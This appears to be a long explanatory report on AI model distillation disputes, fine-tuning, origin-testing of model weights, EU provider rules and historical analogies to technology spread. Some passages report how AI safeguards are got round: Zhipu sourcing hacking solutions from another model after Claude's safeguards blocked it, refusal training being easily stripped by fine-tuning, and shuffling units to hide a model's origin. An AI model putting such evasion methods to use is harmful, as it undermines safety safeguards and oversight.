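All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA backed the general charge in a joint advisory. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports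 that the advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' model development. Three weeks later OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in another campaign. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the connection.

The companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported the June accusation (Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026)). In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply (林's *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026)). The Chinese government has said more. Its foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'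 AI distillation* (2026)), and its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American firms use too (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

Neither government disputes that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic calls it a legitimate way to make smaller models from one's own larger ones, but objects to doing it in secret and without permission. Doing so violates the companies' terms of service, but it is less clear whether it breaks any law. Several AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) note that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that treating such outputs as trade secrets would be legally novel.

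### Resold access and forwarded questions

A developer can also buy the teacher's outputs from someone else. Uren describes a large grey market that sells Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists access to American models, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers keep their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought such transcripts. The grey market would exist without distillation, so banning one AI company's accounts won't end it.

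Besides distillation, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using Claude to answer their own customers' requests. It says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, those customers judged Kimi's ability partly by Claude's answers. The same could happen to a researcher who tests a model through its developer's website. Researchers can avoid the problem by running downloaded weights on their own machines, because the developer then never receives the requests and can't forward them to another model.

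### Did extraction drive the followers' progress?

In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Lambert thinks this exaggerates the role of distillation. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics, because a first batch of good answers gets the student model started. The developer must then do much more training, and reinforcement learning provides a growing share of the final performance. Distillation therefore mattered more a few years ago, when post-training consisted mostly of imitating good answers.

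The amount of text involved supports Anthropic's case more than Lambert's early comments suggest. Interconnects dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used only about 20 billion. By September Anthropic was attributing 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek, and at the same rate Alibaba's 151 million would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The true number of useful tokens is probably much smaller, because requests in a long coding session repeat most of the conversation so far, but a lack of text can't have been what held these companies back.

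Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, though it gives no figures. It also found that a student can become more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking even when the teacher's text contains little about them, because the student acquires the teacher's general reasoning ability. The student does not acquire the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

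Timing is a better test, because a model can't learn from outputs that became available only after it was trained. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that in July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

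Xian's dates make the gap look shorter than it was. Anthropic was restoring access to Fable 5 around 1 July, after the U.S. government had lifted export controls on it, so some customers had already used the model. But even a few extra weeks would have left little time to collect answers, train on them and then run reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on either K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic's September report does not support Kratsios either. It says Moonshot sent most of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models, and it names Fable as a target only for Zhipu.

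Moonshot may still have distilled Opus, which was available for long enough to be used in training K3. It could also have used Fable to train K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, but there is no public evidence either way.

The dates raise a similar problem for the largest accusation, Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Qwen 3.7 Max came out in May, so most of the 151 million exchanges from May to July happened too late to help it. They may have helped Qwen 3.8 Max, which followed in July, or a later model. The total shows how much Alibaba wanted the text, if Anthropic's attribution is right, but it is weak evidence of how good the earlier Qwen models would have been without it.

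MiniMax's behaviour suggests that its staff, at least, found Claude useful. Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's alleged campaign, and within 24 hours nearly half of the traffic had moved to it. A developer running only a small experiment would be unlikely to react so fast.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking in August. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to learn hacking skills from Fable and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then collected solutions to security exercises from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.2 had been weak at hacking, so this fits Lambert's idea that distillation is most useful for a skill the student model lacks.

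Yet GLM-5.3 can't have gotten all its hacking skills from Opus 4.6, since it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's exploit test. The rest must have come from the other American model, Zhipu's own training on security tasks, or both. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. As far as anyone has reported, then, Zhipu came close to Mythos Preview without training on its outputs.

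Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies months on particular skills, and they clearly wanted a lot of it. But the public evidence doesn't show that they would have been far behind without it, and no one has published a comparison of the same student model trained with and without Claude's text. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the effect of a given campaign.

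A student model can also surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model at one point overtook the larger Opus, and Lambert thinks good distillation from Opus was a big part of the reason. He gave this example in Interconnects before Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury Secretary, said in September that China could "never get ahead" because its companies distill American models, and it counts against Bessent's argument.

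### Open models as teachers

A developer can avoid the legal and practical trouble by training on the outputs of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's terms for R1 explicitly allow its use in training other models. China's commerce ministry says some American companies have disclosed that they distilled a large number of Chinese models, though the statement reported by Xinhua doesn't name the companies.

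Open models also make better teachers in some ways. Someone who has the weights can read every probability and use the classic method, if both models divide text into the same tokens. They can also have the student write its own answer and use the teacher to score each token, so the student gets the detailed feedback of distillation on its own mistakes. Developers increasingly use this technique with several specialised teachers at once.

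Closed models are stronger, but Lambert expects that advantage to matter less as open models improve, particularly since the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Once a developer has downloaded an open model such as R1 or Kimi K3, nobody can stop it from using the model to generate training data. Releasing a model's weights therefore speeds up reproduction as well as copying, even among companies that don't want to deploy the model itself.

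### Cutting off access

Closed developers can at least try to stop distillers. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, blocks requests that look like part of a distillation campaign, and asks some customers to prove who they are. CISA recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that a model trained on them learns less (AFCEA). Honest customers whose usage looks suspicious could also get worse answers.

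The U.S. government has mostly offered information. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to tell AI companies about the campaigns and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable, which Uren mocks as a promise to think about doing something. In mid-June the government was planning to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

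Just Security proposes using the Entity List first, then sanctions on the individuals and resellers involved, and finally a freeze on the companies' assets and dealings with Americans. It argues that technical defences alone leave distillers with a lot to gain and almost nothing to lose. The threat of penalties might change that, but Zhipu's case gives reason for doubt, because Anthropic's accusations against it concern the summer of 2026, more than a year after the U.S. put it on the list in January 2025. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the U.S. uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

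In 2026 the government briefly took a much more drastic step and placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them and that customers would regain access. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept practically everyone from using the models. He expected the grey market to be selling access to Fable soon afterwards.

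When access ends, the student's developer can still retrain on the text it has already collected, but it can't query the teacher about the student's new mistakes or learn from the teacher's successor. Withholding a model denies followers a teacher only until another developer sells or releases one that is about as good. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, for example, OpenAI was selling the similar GPT-5.5 within weeks.

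## Is a fine-tuned copy a new model?

A developer who fine-tunes a released model copies the results of expensive pre-training and adds some training of its own. Whether the result counts as a new model depends on the purpose of the question. Its weights are derived from the original's, and its capabilities may go well beyond the original's, but European law usually leaves most of the duties with the original developer.

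### From small adapters to long training runs

The cheapest common method leaves the downloaded weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. In low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2021, the model replaces a grid of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. A square grid as wide as Kimi K3's layers has 7,168 rows and columns, or about 51.4 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 229,376 numbers between them, less than half a percent as many. The developer can share the adapter as a small file, but it is useless without the original weights. The method mainly saves memory, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

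At the other extreme, a developer changes every weight in a training run that lasts weeks and costs more than the original model did.

### How much compute does each stage take?

Pre-training used to take almost all of the compute. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024, and only about 5,000 of them went to post-training. A year later, it reported that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

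The best share of compute for post-training probably grows with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and used it to compare about 400 ways of splitting each compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Performance changed little near the best split, so the upward trend matters more than the exact shares. Kimi K3 is about 4,000 times as large as the 680-million-parameter model, so these shares may not apply to it.

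Cursor, whose AI coding tool is now called Grok Build, went much further when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer* says that 85% of the compute behind the model went into Cursor's additional training.

| Model | Base model's share of training compute | Share left for someone who downloads the base |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At most 91% | At least 9% |
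| 680-million-parameter research model, best split | 72% | 28% |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% |

Someone who downloaded V3's base and repeated DeepSeek's post-training would have avoided nearly the whole training bill, whereas Cursor avoided less than a sixth of its own by starting from Kimi K2.5. But Cursor also avoided the experiments and failed attempts behind Kimi K2.5, and it could start work immediately. It is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total.

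### What post-training alone can do

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve in two months on the same base. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training".

The gains were largest on long, difficult tasks. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours of running time each, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. The improvement was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the score with tools rose from 54.7% to 62.5%. These are Z.ai's own figures, but they fit the idea that post-training improves skill at long tasks more than it adds knowledge.

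OpenAI relied on one base model for much longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o, so for 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone.

A developer needs more than the base model to repeat Z.ai's gains, which the company attributed to more simulated environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects that a follower can't simply distill the environments, the infrastructure to run them or the methods for combining them. It may be able to buy some environments, though, since American data companies reportedly sell them to Chinese laboratories.

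### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, less than two months after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. Cursor's launch post described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and didn't mention Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Users soon asked which model Cursor had built on. The next day Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot added that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said that leaving Kimi out of the launch post was "a miss".

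Cursor then described the training in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 partly because of how well the model predicted Cursor's own code. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on text that was mostly code. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, more of this training led to better results after reinforcement learning.

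During reinforcement learning, Cursor had the model attempt each coding problem several times in a simulated Cursor session, then adjusted all of its weights to favour the better attempts. It also rewarded clear communication and penalised wasted effort. The job used accelerators in three regions, and Cursor's platform could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers in each cluster, so few organisations could do the same training, even with free weights.

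The table compares the base model with the two models Cursor made from it. CursorBench is a private test based on real requests from Cursor's engineers, and Cursor made it harder between versions 3 and 3.1.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
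| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

Composer 2 gained most on the test that most resembled its training. Its lead on SWE-bench Multilingual may be an artefact of Cursor's test software, because Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on the same problems. But Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks, scored almost seven points higher than that.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, its average score should rise while its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts stays about the same. Both rose during Composer 2's training, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. This evidence comes from one company's tests on problems like those in the training, so it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning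 generally teaches models new solutions.

### Capabilities the first developer never tested

A released model can gain capabilities that its developer never tested. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June 2026, so another company with enough compute and good training tasks could have tried to make something like GLM-5.3 from them. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released understated the hacking ability that Z.ai got from the same base model by August. Z.ai says this ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up post-training, although it had also trained the model on security tasks.

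Developers can partly allow for this by fine-tuning a model on dangerous tasks themselves before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. Such a test becomes outdated as others find better training methods and data.

Public fine-tunes of the largest models are still rare. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 but only three fine-tuned ones. Companies such as Cursor keep their fine-tunes private, so the list probably misses the most capable ones.

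Further training can also remove safeguards. AISI judges that anyone with a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

### How to tell a derived model from an independent one

Fine-tuning leaves traces of the original model in the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether two models started from the same random initial weights.

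Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, the processing nodes between the model's input and output. Their order doesn't affect what the model does, so there is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two separately trained models. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit but doesn't change its position.

The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. If the models are related, unit 1 will tend to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so the chance that all h units line up is

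1 ÷ h!

If two models are unrelated, the chance that ten units fall in the same order in both is about one in 3.6 million. The actual test measures how closely the two orders agree, without requiring a perfect match. It then calculates a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would agree at least that well.

Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of this test on 21 open-weight models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 pairs, 69 shared an origin, and the tests identified all 69. One of the related models was Llemma, whose weights had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

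Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that pairs units by how they respond to the same inputs. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works when the two models have different designs. For example, Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B using layers from Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which ones.

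Both versions require the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use them on Composer 2, whose weights Cursor has not released. Neither version can detect distillation, because a student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had released Pangu Pro four days earlier. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

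HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compared the statistical distribution of the weights in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention layers. Other layers also looked very similar, while two of Alibaba's own models differed substantially. The paper concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means using copies of a conventional model's layers as the experts in a larger model and then training the result. HonestAGI argued that the pattern had survived the 13 trillion tokens of training reported in Huawei's documentation.

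ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese news, reports two other pieces of evidence: an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code and a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and that it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

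The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The copyright notice fits Huawei's explanation, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights. The correlation is suggestive, but it is between summaries of the weights, which might be similar in two models with similar designs and training methods even if the models don't share an origin. One pair of Qwen models is also weak evidence of how much unrelated models usually differ. Matching the units directly would be better evidence, and outsiders can attempt it because both companies published their weights.

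### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it works, following a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a rule of thumb for this test is that the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

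Take a base model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, and suppose that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D puts its training compute at

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.88 × 10^24 operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 9.6 × 10^23 operations. A company that fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used, adds 3.84 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/250 of the threshold, so it does not become a provider. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become one.

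A modification at the threshold, one third of the original model's compute, makes up a quarter of the combined total. Cursor's additional training made up 85% of the total for Composer 2.5, about 5.7 times the base model's compute. If the Commission counts compute as Cursor does, Cursor is clearly the provider of that model in Europe. Reinforcement learning would fall below the threshold at the 20% share from the small-model study and above it at the 28% share. As post-training grows, more companies that build on released models may become providers.

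If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. If the base model in the example has no systemic risk, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly a twenty-ninth of its normal level. A modifier can therefore become a provider with less compute when the original developer keeps its own figure secret.

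Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. GLM-5.3 would therefore still be the same model as GLM-5.2. If another company had made GLM-5.3 from the released weights with enough compute, that company would be the provider of a new model.

A test of origin can also give a different answer from the law. Llemma's weights are recognisably descended from Llama 2's, but a single company that trained someone else's model for another 37.5% of its original run would pass the one-third threshold. Even if HonestAGI was right about Pangu, 13 trillion tokens of further training would probably make Huawei the provider, since Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion.

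The European Commission's *General FAQ* still includes the one-third rule and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Their duties then cover only the modification, such as the changes they made and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus package, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports no change to the one-third rule.

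California's SB 53 adds together the computation used for the original training and any later training. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a model that took 9 × 10^25 to train. The fine-tuning uses 22% as much computation as the original training, which is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

Compute is an imperfect guide to how much a modification changes a model's risks. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of its training compute. A regulator could still argue that removing them significantly changes the systemic risk, but the modifier would be hard to find if they never published the result.

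## Which historical cases resemble copying, and which resemble reproduction?

People often predict how AI will spread by comparing it to an older technology, and their prediction can depend on which one they pick. Nuclear weapons are a fair comparison for a model that others have to train for themselves. Nine countries have them, 81 years after the first test. A model with public weights is more like the plans for a plastic pistol that people downloaded more than 100,000 times in two days in 2013.

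A case resembles copying if having one example lets the holder make more at almost no cost, and reproduction if each newcomer has to rebuild the means of production. The answer can depend on which object changes hands. Someone can easily make another 3D-printed pistol from the design file, but not from the pistol itself. A diagram of an atomic bomb is also easy to photocopy, but the diagram isn't enough to build the bomb, so it also matters what else the recipient needs and whether that is already on sale.

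### Software and printable guns

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email that could run on an ordinary personal computer. U.S. law treated strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence, but the program soon turned up abroad. In February 1993 the government began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting munitions, then dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Although investigators could pressure Zimmermann, they could do nothing about the copies. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book, which people abroad could legally buy, scan and turn back into software.

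The leak of EternalBlue did much more damage. The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this program to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it kept secret for several years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. Within weeks, attackers had used another leaked NSA tool, DoublePulsar, to infect more than 200,000 computers. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. It infected more than 300,000 computers and caused losses of up to $4 billion, although Microsoft had issued a patch in March. Another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit in June.

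Downloading EternalBlue took minutes, so the 28 days were mostly the time the attackers took to build something with it and launch it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 also has work to do before the model runs. The years before the leak matter more for forecasting. The file had always been easy to copy, but the public couldn't get it until the Shadow Brokers published it, so a forecaster can't predict when copying will start from how fast it is.

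The third case, also hardware, is the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, published the files on 6 May 2013. The State Department demanded their removal two days later, after people had downloaded them 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites still offer them. Besides the files, a user needed a printer and a nail for the firing pin.

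Large open-weight models resemble the Liberator more than they resemble PGP. The file is free, but the machine needed to use it is expensive, and the number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people have used it. Unlike the Liberator, though, a model can reach many people through one machine. The owner of a cluster running K3 can serve thousands of people who own no chips, while each pistol takes more plastic and hours of printing and can be fired only by the person holding it.

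### Bombs and bombers

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Soviet scientists decided that copying the American bomb was safer than finishing their own design, and they tested a very close copy on 29 August 1949.

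The Soviet Union took four years to build its atomic bomb, slightly longer than the whole American project, according to MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). It had to create an atomic industry, build unusual equipment and train people to use it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 staff but needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

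Britain had documents and more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission, some of whom compiled a manual from memory. It still took five years to build an atomic bomb. In 1944 British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Nobody from the mission knew how to make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. The explosive parts shrank unevenly in their casts, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

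The table uses MacKenzie's dates, some of which are approximate.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Outside help with the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
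| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No known design help |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Soviet training and equipment, and shredded but legible notes |

Every later programme took longer than the first to reach an atomic test, but the next step, to a hydrogen bomb, was often quicker. The Soviet Union, Britain and China each took less than the seven years the United States needed. Each already had a working industry and an experienced staff, much as a company that has reproduced one model has a team that can train the next.

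These dates don't show how long it takes to follow a diagram, because most of the programmes had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon. MacKenzie says there is no way to separate the two, and that urgency and budgets also differed. Dennis's partial list of what a country needs for a bomb, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes nuclear material, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, test sites and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

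Designing a nuclear weapon on paper may be the easy part. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they did it. But they never had to make plutonium or build the weapon.

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber from actual aircraft. In 1944 American crews made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept three of the bombers. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29 did.

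Tupolev's engineers could measure every part, but Soviet factories couldn't make all of them. American aluminium came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch and Soviet aluminium in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses and recheck the weight and strength. They used a Soviet design for the engines. Although the Soviet Union already had three B-29s, it had to set up production lines before it could build the Tu-4, of which it eventually made 847.

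### Skills that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the delay in weapons programmes to tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, for example in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. A newcomer has to learn it from someone who has it or work it out again.

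Even the people who invented the atomic bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. Three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

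The best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), concerns a much smaller device, the TEA laser, which is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports.

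The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Talking to a well-informed person who had never built one didn't help. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A visitor would have seen that the capacitor had to be close to the electrode, on a metal frame.

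The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One British laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve because its source had implied that small errors would ruin them. An American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and they worked well.

Collins chose a new field in which few people had yet learned the relevant skills, and he admits that it probably suits his argument unusually well. Written instructions were also improving, and by the time he published, one article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Some firms had begun selling finished lasers. One British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, but the purchase did not give it the ability to make another.

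A file of weights is a strange case under these definitions. Nobody can read a trained model's programming skill from the numbers, and its developer couldn't write that skill down as rules, but the file contains the whole skill and can be copied as easily as a document. The file contains little of the developer's own skill at choosing data, fixing failed runs and designing training tasks. Someone training a rival model needs that skill, while someone who downloads the weights needs only the more modest skill of running the model.

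### Can a newcomer buy the skill?

Much of what weapons programmes once had to build is now on sale, including fast computers, precision tools and software. MacKenzie calls this "black boxing", because a buyer can use a machine without knowing how to make one. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs. It also had plenty of money and trained scientists, but by 1991 it still had no bomb, partly because an Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981 and partly because it lacked skilled specialists.

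U.S. officials said China had given Pakistan detailed plans for a weapon that had exploded successfully in 1966, yet Pakistan took several years to master the explosive system. MacKenzie quotes an official who compared the plans to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first attempt.

The Iraqi case gives reason to doubt that published recipes and AI agents can replace experienced staff, but it has limits as a guide to AI. A team training a model can check its progress every few minutes and restart from a saved point. It can also run someone else's training code exactly as published, which nobody can do with a method for casting uranium. The nanochat project has already made it possible to train a GPT-2-level model by buying a few hours of chip time, though no one has done the same for a frontier model.

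News that a task is possible can spread without the skill to do it. The Soviet Union had only a modest atomic programme until Hiroshima, then made the bomb a top priority. Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build one. GPT-3 had a similar effect on Google and DeepMind, which already had the people and chips they needed.

### How much does imitation save?

Most products are much easier to imitate than a bomb. In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of imitation costs and times, covering 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. According to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitating a product cost on average about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. No imitator had yet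 appeared for 14 of the products, so their figures are the innovating companies' estimates.

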